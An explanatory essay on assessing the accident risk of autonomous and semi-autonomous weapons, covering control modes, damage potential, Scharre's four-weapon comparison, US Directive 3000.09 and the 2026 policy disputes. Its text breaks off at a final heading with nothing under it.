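# Assessing and managing the operational risk of autonomous weapons

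## What counts as an accident with an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected or approved. Armed forces can build either, sometimes from much the same parts. An autonomous weapon can keep fighting after the enemy has jammed its radio link, and it doesn't need an operator for every shot. A weapon that waits for approval gives a person the chance to notice that an apparent enemy vehicle is an ambulance. Both kinds can kill the wrong people, so a military choosing between them has to judge how likely each is to attack the wrong target and how much harm each could do before anyone stops it.

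In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) framed the problem as a comparison and assumed a weapon that works properly under most conditions but may fail under the rest. Much of the vocabulary comes from a 2012 US policy that the Department of Defense reissued as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known in the field as Directive 3000.09 or "the directive".

### Three ways of controlling a weapon

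In semi-autonomous operation (a "human in the loop"), the machine does part of the work and a person chooses the target. One example is the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, which is a small aircraft that circles over an area before diving into its target and exploding. An operator largely pilots it, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). The Department of Defense also counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, including those that lock on to a target only after launch, provided that the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on. The crew may be unable to call such a missile back, but it is still semi-autonomous because a person chose that target, or that definite group of targets, beforehand.

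A supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it (a "human on the loop"). The usual reason for wanting one is to defend against a salvo of incoming missiles, which could arrive before an operator had approved every shot. Tan gives the example of the Altius, a loitering munition designed to allow supervised operation, but its users reportedly operate it as a semi-autonomous weapon. Whether a weapon is supervised or semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on the crew and its orders, and can't be determined from the hardware alone.

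In fully autonomous operation (a "human out of the loop"), the operator cannot monitor the weapon and intervene in time. Scharre compares it to a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner learns how it performed only after coming home. Tan classes the Israeli Harpy as autonomous because it searches an area for radar transmitters and dives into one without a person choosing the target. Whether the Turkish Kargu-2 drone is autonomous remains in dispute.

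None of this depends on how sophisticated the machine is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, points out that the American definitions rest on the operator's role, not on the technology. The Harpy has the narrow job of finding a certain kind of radio signal, and does it unsupervised. The drones over Ukraine use more elaborate technology but are under closer human control. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes automatic target recognition there as routine, yet reports that a typical strike still takes three to six people, including a pilot for each drone and a commander who decides whether to attack.

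How dangerous a system is also depends on its task. Scharre calls the harm that a system can do by performing its task wrongly its inherent hazard. His example is a self-driving car, which is far less dangerous on a closed track than in streets full of pedestrians. Similarly, a gun that fires at missiles over open sea and a gun that fires at vehicles on a public road could share a control mode and even a computer, but the harm from a wrong shot would be quite different.

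It helps to consider these properties separately because they affect risk in different ways. Complexity makes a weapon's behaviour harder to foresee, the control mode affects how long an error can continue, and the task and its surroundings determine how bad each error is. Arguments about "AI weapons" in general tend not to distinguish between these properties.

### Accidents, loss of control and risk

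An unintended engagement is a use of force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The Department of Defense defines the term slightly differently, and its wording affects which events count as accidents. Its 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced, covered force "resulting in damage" to unintended targets. The 2023 definition covers force "against" them, so on a plain reading it now includes a missile that flies at a friendly aircraft and misses. The newer definition is more useful because near misses help show how often a weapon goes wrong.

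Loss of control is a situation in which the weapon no longer behaves as its operators intend, whatever the cause. It overlaps with unintended engagement, but either can occur without the other. A drone that loses its bearings and falls into an empty field is out of control but has harmed no one. Early in the recent US war with Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), American forces struck a girls' school because reportedly outdated data marked it as a military site. If that account is right, the weapon may have gone exactly where its operators sent it, but the engagement was unintended because they meant to hit a military site. A count limited to loss of control would omit such strikes and understate the risk of weapons that depend on people choosing targets.

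Risk combines the probability of a failure with its consequence. Scharre defines the probability as the likelihood that the system behaves contrary to the operator's intention in a particular environment, and the consequence as the damage it could do there before the operator corrects it or it stops (its damage potential). The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

expected harm = probability of failure × harm per failure

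In a hypothetical comparison, a semi-autonomous weapon fails once in 1,000 missions and kills two people each time, while an autonomous weapon fails once in 5,000 missions but kills 20 people before it stops. Over 5,000 missions, the semi-autonomous weapon fails five times and kills ten people, while the autonomous weapon fails once and kills 20. The autonomous weapon is therefore more dangerous, even though it fails less often. If it killed five people per failure instead of 20, it would be the less dangerous of the two, so comparing their risk requires both the failure rate and the number of deaths per failure.

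Multiplying probability by consequence hides whether deaths happen together or over time. Twenty deaths in one afternoon, perhaps of allied soldiers or during a diplomatic crisis, can have effects that twenty deaths spread over years would not. This is a reason to report the probability and the consequence separately as well as their product. Estimates of both hold only for the environment in which they were made, so a weapon has no single failure rate that applies everywhere.

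### Predicting and correcting

According to Scharre, an operator with effective control of an autonomous weapon can predict what it will do in the environment where it is sent and can correct it when it errs. Prediction includes knowing the conditions under which the weapon will fail, so that the operator can keep it away from them.

After releasing a fully autonomous weapon, a crew can rely only on prediction until the weapon finishes its task or runs out of fuel or ammunition. The crew has to be right about the search area as well as the weapon. If the weapon attacks radar transmitters, for example, the crew needs to know both which signals it will accept as targets and which transmitters might come on in the area over the next few hours, including those of an allied ship or a civilian airport.

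In supervised operation, a human operator has a chance to correct the weapon, but only after a delay. The operator has to notice that something is wrong and decide what to do, and the signal then takes time to reach the weapon. In semi-autonomous operation, the weapon waits for approval, so a person can withhold it before the weapon does any harm, although with a fire-and-forget missile that opportunity ends at launch.

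*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) requires that all AI in national security use be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition includes Scharre's second ability but not his first, prediction, which the memorandum covers only indirectly, through separate requirements for reliability (performing as required under given conditions) and robustness (keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones). Taken literally, the definition also fits badly with full autonomy, since an operator who cannot observe a weapon is in no position to correct it, though the words "as needed" may allow lawyers to interpret it differently.

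### Why weapons fail

The Department of Defense gives a long list of causes of failure, which comes down to these:

- Malfunction: a part breaks or wears out, such as a sensor or a radio.
- Software error: the code contains a mistake, and every weapon that runs the same version has the same mistake.
- Operator error: someone enters the wrong search area or misreads the display. The Department lists faulty interaction between human and machine as well, because a confusing screen can mislead a competent operator.
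- Unforeseen surroundings: the weapon meets a situation that its designers and testers never imagined. Scharre calls the underlying weakness "brittleness". A machine follows its programming even where a person would see at once that the instructions no longer make sense.
- Enemy interference: an opponent drowns out signals (jamming), sends false ones (spoofing), sets out decoys, breaks into the software or tampers with components before delivery.

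Several of these can happen to a weapon that works exactly as its engineers designed it. The Department's definition of failure allows for that because it covers a weapon that cannot perform "as intended or designed", and on a battlefield a weapon may perform as designed but not as intended.

A supervised weapon depends on a link to its operator. If an enemy jams the link and the weapon keeps attacking, it has become a fully autonomous weapon, even if it is officially classified as supervised. Anyone assessing a supervised weapon should therefore check what it does when it loses the link.

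### What is not an accident

If an enemy tricks a weapon into attacking the wrong thing, the attack counts as an accident because the operators did not intend it. Deliberate misuse by the operators is not an accident. A commander who orders an attack on civilians, and whose weapon carries it out, has full control of the weapon. Predicting the weapon's behavior better and correcting it faster would not prevent such an attack, and might make it easier. Scharre likewise distinguishes mistakes in war from deliberate atrocities.

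Recklessness falls in between. A commander might send a weapon into a busy town knowing that it often confuses buses with army lorries. If it hit a bus, that would be an unintended engagement, because the commander did not want it to happen, but the commander knew that it could.

The definition also excludes collateral damage that is lawful and expected. If a commander foresees that a strike on an ammunition store will kill people nearby, judges that the law of war permits the strike, and goes ahead, those deaths are not accidental. The Department does count harm beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, which it calls an unintended engagement. Whether harm counts as an accident therefore depends on a legal and military judgement, and two armies with identical weapons and identical results could report different numbers of accidents. A fair comparison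 of weapons would record all harm to civilians before classifying any of it as accidental.

### The dispute over definitions in 2026

These definitions became a matter of public dispute in 2026. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it refused because its chief executive considered the most advanced AI systems "simply not reliable enough" for them. The directive's glossary has no entry for "fully autonomous", so an outsider cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the refusal covered supervised weapons. On 5 June the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and the review was still under way in late July.

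Official documents define even the basic categories differently. The Department of Defense counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, while the Congressional Research Service treats them as a separate class and reserves "autonomous" for weapons with a human out of the loop. Two correct counts of a country's autonomous weapons could therefore differ.

Semi-autonomous weapons may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, but Tan questions how far this category extends. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Tan thinks it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. He also thinks the policy is unclear about very broad groups, such as "any armored vehicle", but the directive is clearer on this than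 he suggests, since a general class or a particular model of tank is not a specific target group. The scattered formation is harder to classify. Drones that search the area and pick out single tanks are functioning as autonomous weapons, but if they are still labeled semi-autonomous, they avoid the senior review that autonomous weapons normally need.

Bondar and Mande, in the CSIS paper, object that people apply the definition to the drone or missile, when the software that directs many drones at once increasingly chooses the targets. They would count any such software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human action. This is reasonable for risk assessment, because one fault in that software could misdirect every drone under it (a common-cause failure). But their proposal would also cover any AI agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill",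 which could include a program that labels buildings on a map. The school in Iran suggests that such programs deserve scrutiny, but it is less clear whether calling them weapons helps.

Every US system must meet the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that this standard has never been clearly defined. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text that would define it as requiring that operators be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its operation, and that the system have fail-safes that allow manual control. If Congress enacted this definition and the Pentagon applied it strictly, a fully autonomous weapon in Scharre's sense would be unlikely to meet the standard. The text would also create a register of failures and near misses.

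Officials have added to the confusion. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop", but the directive contains no such requirement. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials and world leaders often cite this non-existent rule. A planner who believes the rule exists may count human approval as a safeguard on a weapon that does not have it.

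### How far such weapons are in use

CSIS says Russia has fielded fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and names the V2U drone, but it also says no one has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", so the extent of their use there is uncertain. Tan knows of no report that the United States has deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon has not said whether it has. The Pentagon is still preparing for more autonomy. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reported in September that a new combatant command was planned. By 2 December, the project's leaders had set deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

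## The case for keeping human approval as a safeguard

Scharre's main point in his 2016 report was that an autonomous weapon may be more dangerous than one that waits for approval, even if it fails less often, because it can do more harm before anyone intervenes. He argued only from safety and set aside whether a machine ought to kill. He accepted that autonomous weapons may well perform better than people under normal conditions, and that better testing, training and cybersecurity can make failures rarer, but he didn't think anyone could eliminate them. Complex systems eventually meet combinations of events that nobody tested (the idea behind normal accident theory), and in war an enemy is looking for those combinations. A military therefore has to consider how much damage a weapon could do when it fails.

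### How damage potential builds up

This damage potential starts with the weapon's inherent hazard, to which its armament, task and surroundings all contribute. An autonomous weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one that fires a taser. Scharre also considers a weapon that attacks people more hazardous to civilians than one that attacks only tanks or radars. That seems right, since a civilian resembles a soldier far more closely than a bus resembles a radar.

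The inherent hazard determines the harm from one wrong attack. The number of wrong attacks depends on how long the failure takes to correct and how fast the weapon fires. Suppose a supervised gun fires at a new target every three seconds, and its operator needs 30 seconds to stop it after an error. The gun can make about ten wrong attacks. If it fired once a minute, the same operator would stop it after one. A supervisor therefore gives less protection when the weapon fires faster. Scharre compares this to a self-driving car, in which a brake and steering wheel are useful to an attentive driver at low speed. At highway speed in dense traffic, he calls them "merely the illusion of control", particularly if the driver's attention has wandered.

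Even if nobody intervenes, a weapon's ammunition and reach limit the damage it can do. Reach depends on time as well as distance, because a weapon that stays in the air for ten hours will pass more things it could mistake for a target than one that stays up for ten minutes. Scharre contrasts an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs with a small drone carrying a pistol. Both could be fully autonomous, but the bomber could do far more damage.

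Scharre gives no formula. His variables fit together roughly like this:

damage potential = harm per wrong attack × number of wrong attacks before the weapon stops

Three limits apply to the number of wrong attacks: how many the weapon can make before someone corrects it (its speed multiplied by the delay), how many its ammunition allows, and how many objects within reach it would mistake for targets. The lowest of these limits is the one that counts. A quicker stop button does nothing for a weapon with a single warhead, but for a fast gun with 1,000 rounds in a crowded area it could make most of the difference. (This is only approximate, since a weapon might attack the same object several times.)

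Because identical weapons share their software flaws, and an enemy who has found a way into one can probably get into the rest, Scharre wants militaries to add up the damage potential of all the weapons of a type that are operating at the same time. People make mistakes constantly, he argues, but thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way. This contrast is slightly overstated, because people who share a faulty map or a bad order can also go wrong together. Even then, some of them may not make the mistake, and one may question the map or the order.

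A weapon that has stopped responding to commands can also cause trouble without attacking anything. Scharre credits John Borrie, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, with comparing it to a minefield. Nobody, including the weapon's owners, can safely move through the area.

### One flaw in four weapons

To show how much these variables matter, Scharre compared four weapons that attack radars. The HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar signals, and the Israeli Harpy are real. The other two are hypothetical drones that fire missiles and return to base. He supposed that all four use the same seeker and targeting algorithm, and that the algorithm begins to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

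| Weapon | Time in the air | Most wrong targets in one flight | What a person approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile (semi-autonomous) | About 4.5 minutes | One | An attack on a particular radar |
| Harpy (fully autonomous) | Over 2.5 hours | One | Attacks on radars in a wide area |
| Semi-autonomous drone | Hours | One for each approval | Each attack |
| Fully autonomous drone | 8 to 24 hours | As many as its missiles allow | The drone's mission |

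A crew has to fire a High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM) at a known or likely radar, because the missile has little ability to search. A flaw in the missile can endanger a friendly or civilian object only if that object is in the seeker's view during the short time the seeker is on. If the missile hits the wrong target, the crew can stop firing HARMs.

The Harpy stays in the air more than 30 times as long as the HARM and searches a wide area, so it is much more likely to come across something that it will misidentify. Scharre says that this gives it a greater damage potential than the HARM even if the warheads are the same size. The worst that a single Harpy or HARM can do is destroy one wrong target, though the Harpy is more likely to do so. The difference in damage appears when a crew launches several. After a mistake, the crew can stop launching Harpies, but it may be unable to recall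 those already in the air, which may have two hours of searching left. The crew also has to find out about the mistake, which is harder when nobody was watching.

The semi-autonomous drone could search for as long as a Harpy. When it found what looked like an enemy radar, it would send the target data to a controller, perhaps with a picture of the target and its surroundings, and wait for approval before firing a missile much like a HARM. If the flaw sent that missile to the wrong place, the controller could account for the flaw in later attacks or cancel them.

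The fully autonomous drone has the same algorithm and the same flaw as the semi-autonomous drone, and could carry the same missiles, but it has no human controller to stop it. It would keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, possibly across thousands of miles.

How much difference the controller makes depends on how soon they notice a flaw. Suppose each drone carries six missiles and the controller of the semi-autonomous one catches the flaw after a single wrong attack. The autonomous drone could then do six times as much damage, so it would have to fail less than one-sixth as often to be safer. If the controller needed three wrong attacks to notice, the autonomous drone would only have to fail less than half as often. If the controller approved everything the machine proposed, the two drones would do the same damage. Scharre addresses this in a footnote by assuming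 that operators get enough information for an informed decision and don't merely give pro forma approval.

His argument therefore sets a standard that an autonomous weapon has to meet, and some might meet it. Scharre goes further when he writes that autonomous weapons carry a "qualitatively different" level of risk. That looks too strong for one drone with a few missiles, but it is easier to defend for a fleet. Fifty autonomous drones with six missiles each could make 300 wrong attacks before anybody learned of a flaw they shared. If 50 people controlled the drones instead, the first to see something odd could warn the other 49.

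### What a person decides at launch

The four weapons also differ in what their operators know when they decide to attack. A crew that fires a HARM has a particular radar in mind and can consider whether it stands in a town and how close the nearest civilians are, which the missile can't do. A crew that launches a Harpy can judge only whether attacking radars somewhere in the area is worth the likely overall harm. If one of those radars turns out to be beside a hospital, nobody will have weighed the harm of attacking that particular radar.

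When Scharre wrote this, autonomous weapons "generally" did not exist. They have since killed people in Ukraine, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). Two years ago, a swarm of ten drones hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. Autonomous weapons have also killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the decision to use the Bakhmut swarm, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. Launching the swarm is an extreme version of the Harpy crew's decision. It may be reasonable if the area contains only enemy soldiers, but the operators have to be right about that for as long as the drones are searching.

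Drones that can return to base pose another problem because they can go on patrol before any fighting has started. A Harpy can't come back, so launching one already amounts to a decision to use force. Scharre thinks commanders might well want to send autonomous drones on patrol in a crisis, because they have no crew to lose and could react quickly and defend themselves if an enemy jammed their links. But an armed autonomous drone on patrol could in effect start a war. It might correctly identify an enemy radar of a type on its target list and destroy it when its commander wanted no attack. Better target recognition would not prevent such an unintended engagement.

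Scharre returned to this in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He said that commanders can tell soldiers they may defend themselves but mustn't start a war, and that soldiers will do their best to work out what that means in their situation. He doubted that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, but said they might.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

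A person can act as a safeguard without aiming the weapon. Scharre distinguishes three roles a human operator may play. An "essential operator" does something the weapon needs in order to work, such as steering it. A "moral agent" judges whether an attack is worth the harm it will cause. A "fail-safe" stops the weapon if it malfunctions or if circumstances have changed.

One of his examples comes from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E jets went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia with a bomb that a crew member steers using a camera in its nose. The crew launched it at coordinates from headquarters. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively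 identify as a radar. The officer was doing all three jobs at once. A satellite-guided bomb would have needed no steering, but someone could still have called off the strike if the bomb had a data link and the crew could see the target.

Scharre expects machines to take over steering and aiming, often with better results than people. He thinks the other two jobs are much harder to automate, so he wants to divide the work between people and machines, which he calls human-machine teaming or "centaur warfighting". One example is the American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its radars detect and track each incoming round, and its software marks a no-fire zone around every friendly aircraft more reliably than a person could. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way before authorising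 the shot. The system would shoot down a friendly aircraft only if both the software and the operator made a mistake.

The name "centaur" comes from a form of chess in which a person and a computer play as a team. In 2016 Scharre wrote that such teams beat both people and computers playing alone. But he concedes in a footnote that the person adds nothing, and may introduce errors, when players have only 30 to 60 seconds to move. As computers improve, he expects people to eventually add nothing at any speed. If picking targets is like picking chess moves, then human approval is a temporary measure. The better argument for human approval is that war, unlike chess, has no fixed rules or board. The officer over Serbia was useful because the coordinates were wrong, and a machine relying on them would have had no reason to look for a church.

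Scharre accepts that accidents can still happen with a person in the loop. American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 with people in control, and he credits their crews only with keeping the accidents from multiplying. A stronger objection is that the person may stop being a check at all. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that supervision "collapses under realistic operational conditions". It says that machines work faster than people can think, and that operators have too little time and tend to accept the machine's output (automation bias), so supervision turns into rubber-stamping. Scharre had already warned that badly trained crews would be "in the loop in name only". But he was more optimistic about fixing the problem, believing that training and a culture of personal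 responsibility could keep operators alert, whereas ARI attributes the failure to the conditions of the work.

### Wires, switches and lost links

Scharre accepts that some weapons must fire without waiting for human approval. By his 2016 count, at least 30 countries had defences against aircraft, rockets or missiles with a supervised autonomous mode. He considers their value clear and their risk tolerable, partly because they protect occupied ships, bases and vehicles, and target objects rather than people.

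He also stresses that the crew of such a system can physically reach it. Their controls connect by wire, so an enemy can't jam them, and if the software stops responding to commands, someone can disable the weapon by hand. An operator who supervises a weapon from far away has to send a command by radio to software on board. A hacker who made the weapon attack the wrong targets might also block the command to stop, so the weapon and the means of stopping it would fail together (a common-cause failure). Two weapons with the same computer and the same supervised mode can therefore carry quite different risks if one is bolted to a ship's deck and the other is 200 miles from its operator.

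A remote weapon also needs a rule for what to do when its link fails, and Scharre describes three such rules. Suppose a drone loses contact with its controller on its way to destroy a radar the controller has approved as a target. It then detects a second radar that nobody has approved, and an enemy fighter starts shooting at the drone.

- Fail-safe: the drone attacks only the approved radar. It may jam the fighter or use other non-lethal measures, but it can't shoot back, so it may well be lost.
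- Fail-dangerous: the drone attacks only the approved radar, but may use limited, proportionate lethal force against the fighter to save itself.
- Fail-deadly: the drone may attack the approved radar, the fighter and the second radar, along with any other targets it finds.

When the link breaks, a fail-safe drone remains a semi-autonomous weapon, while a fail-deadly drone becomes fully autonomous. A fail-dangerous drone is semi-autonomous in attack and autonomous in self-defence. Scharre thinks this might be a sensible compromise for aircraft that have to operate out of contact. But the drone would still decide what counts as an attack on it, which could go badly wrong during a crisis, when opposing forces often fly their aircraft close to each other without meaning to fight.

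Scharre notes that a fail-deadly rule may sometimes mean less risk to friendly forces overall, even though the names suggest an order from best to worst. For example, drones that protect a convoy would be little use if an enemy could switch them off by jamming. But if the drones have a flaw, the same jamming prevents anyone from stopping them.

### When there is no time or no contact

The usual objection to human approval is that it will be too slow or impossible in a serious war. In an interview for Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre named speed and lost communications as the two compelling reasons to take a person out of the loop entirely. If someone fires a rocket-propelled grenade at an armoured vehicle, the vehicle's defences have to hit the grenade before a crew member could respond.

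He proposes a supervised mode for cases like the grenade, but he doesn't think most other uses of force need the same speed. Missiles and torpedoes already guide themselves after launch, so the only delay comes from the approval, which needn't take long. When the attackers are on foot, the delay hardly matters, because they can't run far enough in a few seconds to change the outcome.

Scharre argues that jamming rarely cuts off all communication. Capable militaries have radios that resist jamming, and although these have a short range and carry little data, they can send a controller a request to attack with one picture of the target. He therefore imagines drones at the front of a formation, with their controllers in crewed vehicles far enough forward to stay within range. Drones need no link to attack fixed targets, such as bridges, that someone has approved beforehand. The remaining difficulty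 is mobile enemy radars and missile launchers that appear where no controller is within range. In 2016 Scharre wrote that it was "not clear how necessary" offensive autonomous weapons would be for fighting in such places.

This reply has drawbacks. Controllers in nearby vehicles are within reach of the enemy, and one reason to use drones is to keep people out of danger. Approval also takes up people's time, which becomes a serious problem when there are many drones. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that about 10,000 drones were operating on the front lines in Ukraine and needed about 10,000 people to fly them, whereas autonomy could let one person launch a swarm of 100. In 2016 he argued that approving attacks takes far less work than flying. But if 100 drones each found a target within the same ten minutes, a single controller would have six seconds for each decision, which is enough time to approve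 an attack but probably not to notice a church.

Some people argue for deliberately removing the communications link, since an enemy could use it to hack the weapon. Scharre calls this "a strange choice". Malicious software can still get in during maintenance or on a USB stick, and without a link nobody can call the weapon back. Removing the link might make a hack somewhat less likely, but it could also make one far more harmful.

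### How necessary must the weapon be?

Scharre assumes that the weapon works lawfully under most conditions. He calls this assumption "contestable", but thinks it already held in 2016 for some limited uses, such as attacks on military vessels under the sea, where there are no civilians. The assumption favours autonomous weapons, which strengthens his argument. If a weapon that usually works is risky because of its rare failures, one that regularly confuses buses with lorries is riskier. But the assumption also means that he says little about how often a weapon fails in ordinary use.

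He leaves room for militaries to use some autonomous weapons. He wants them to weigh the worst that a system could do against the consequences of managing without it, an approach he takes from Charles Perrow, the sociologist who developed normal accident theory. He writes that "the military necessity of autonomous weapons must be quite high" to justify the risk, since some failures are inevitable over a long enough period. In his view, supervised defences against missiles pass this test, and limited self-defence for drones out of contact may pass it. He finds the need for offensive autonomous weapons unclear, and the usefulness of fully autonomous weapons against people "questionable, at best".

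"Quite high" is vague, and Scharre offers no threshold. He also concedes that a country fighting for its existence may logically take risks that a safer country would refuse. Ukraine and the United States could therefore both apply his test correctly to the same drone and reach different answers. The hard part for a military using the test is estimating how many more targets it would miss, and how many more casualties it would suffer, with the semi-autonomous version of the weapon. Scharre's report gives no figures for this.

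### What Scharre has said since

He has since changed some of his views. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said there was probably a case for autonomous weapons in very intense wars, such as using a swarm of drones to attack enemy radars while the enemy jams their communications. He saw no good way to do this with a person in the loop. The mission is nearly the same as the one in his four-weapon comparison, but his new answer leaves little room for the nearby controllers he relied on in 2016. He still thought militaries could keep people in the loop for attacks on human beings. He granted that jamming in Ukraine gives armies a military reason not to, but considered that reason less pressing.

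He has also become more doubtful that people can keep up with machines. In Foreign Affairs (2024), he warned that military competition would probably lead to war at machine speed and beyond human control. He thought a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic but called for narrower international limits. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), a commentary for CNAS, the Washington think tank where he is executive vice-president, he wrote that as people hand more tasks to machines, they "will not be able to effectively supervise everything AI is doing" and will have to trust it. He also urged the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and keep it under human control, but didn't explain how a commander should choose when the two conflict.

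The commentary warns that an AI system that analyses intelligence might mainly show analysts what confirms their existing beliefs, or invent things. His 2016 report barely discussed this problem. Human approval would then be a weaker check, because the person approving an attack would be relying on the machine's version of the facts. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran, and according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), AI tools were already helping to synthesise intelligence and prioritise targets. The crew over Serbia could overrule their headquarters because they had their own camera. An operator whose only evidence is a label on a screen has much less information to judge by, even though both weapons count as semi-autonomous.

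Scharre's view on how to limit the damage from a failure has hardly changed. He told 80,000 Hours that militaries should assume accidents will happen and build in "human circuit breakers", like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. A malfunctioning weapon could then do only limited harm before it needed a person's approval to continue. For instance, an autonomous drone might stop after firing two missiles until someone renewed its permission. This would work even if its communications were jammed, because a drone that received no signal would stay stopped. It wouldn't prevent the first two wrong attacks, and 50 drones with the same flaw could still make 100, so a military would also have to limit how many it had in the air at once.

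## The case for accepting the risk after testing and review

Scharre and the defence ministries agree that complex weapons will sometimes fail, and the ministries add that every weapon they own does too. Shells fall short and guided bombs go astray, but armed forces use them because they have tested the weapons, trained the crews and decided that the remaining risk is worth taking. The ministries would treat an autonomous weapon the same way, but more strictly. Engineers design it to fail rarely and do limited harm when it does, testers try to make it fail, and a senior official reviews the results and signs a risk acceptance, which is a formal decision by a named authority to use a system despite its remaining risk.

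The most detailed public version of this approach is the American directive 3000.09. Scharre (2023), who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original in 2012, analysed the current text in *NOTEWORTHY*. When the revision came out, Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, explaining that the directive sets requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but does not prohibit any particular weapon.

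The directive aims to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", but its glossary gives "minimize" an unusual meaning. The Department of Defense uses it to mean reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and rules out minimizing risk by never firing. That is sensible, since a weapon that never fires protects nobody, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. Its drafters left others to set one, and evidently thought it could be done, because they put an under secretary in charge of research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

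Part of the case rests on the military's self-interest. Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about the coming rewrite of the directive, because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have good reason to avoid weapons that might attack their own troops, but less reason to worry about weapons that mistake buses for army lorries 200 miles behind enemy lines, where they may never hear of the error. Written requirements matter most for errors like these.

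### What the weapon and its crew must be able to do

Testing has to show that the weapon works as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". For a weapon that hunts radars, testers would need opponents who switch radars off, move them and imitate them, because predictable dummy transmitters wouldn't be an adequate test. Testers also have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which nobody designed and which comes from the way the parts interact. And they have to attack the weapon's software as a hacker would.

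Testing continues after the weapon has passed its first operational trials. The military service that owns it must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. If an update gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a different routine for a lost radio link, the Pentagon's chief of operational testing can order separate tests of that state. For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms. Quick reprogramming partly answers Scharre's worry about identical flaws in identical weapons, because one correction can repair the whole fleet, except for weapons already in the air.

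The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The 2012 text mentioned only time, and the 2023 revision added the area and other operating constraints. The time and area limits both reduce the damage a weapon could do.

However, the directive sets no maximum time or area. Scharre's hypothetical drone that patrols for up to 24 hours with several missiles would comply if its commander wanted a 24-hour patrol and the drone returned on time. Staying within the area limit also depends on the weapon accurately tracking its position, which is hard to guarantee when an enemy is jamming or faking satellite navigation signals.

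The display must show operators which actions they have to take, which the machine will take, and the system's status, and it must give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do, and must review that training periodically. These rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons, so on paper they address the operator who is "in the loop in name only". Before fielding a weapon, the service has to demonstrate that the displays and training let people exercise appropriate judgment, but it doesn't have to measure how often operators notice a wrong target.

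"Appropriate" judgment can also be quite distant from the attack. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 American white paper that calls the word "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. The paper explains that judgment over the use of force doesn't require manual control, and that broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon can be enough. On that reading, a crew that launches a Harpy into a carefully chosen area has exercised judgment.

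One of the Department's ethical principles for AI is harder to reconcile with such a weapon. It requires engineers to design AI so that somebody or something can "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A munition out of radio contact would have to detect its own unintended behaviour, and one with a flawed targeting algorithm is likely to fail to do so.

The directive requires both the security measures and the standard of testing to suit the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. An armed bomber should therefore face a more demanding programme than a small drone with one warhead, although the directive leaves the people running the programme to judge how much more demanding it should be.

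### Two approvals, four exemptions and a waiver

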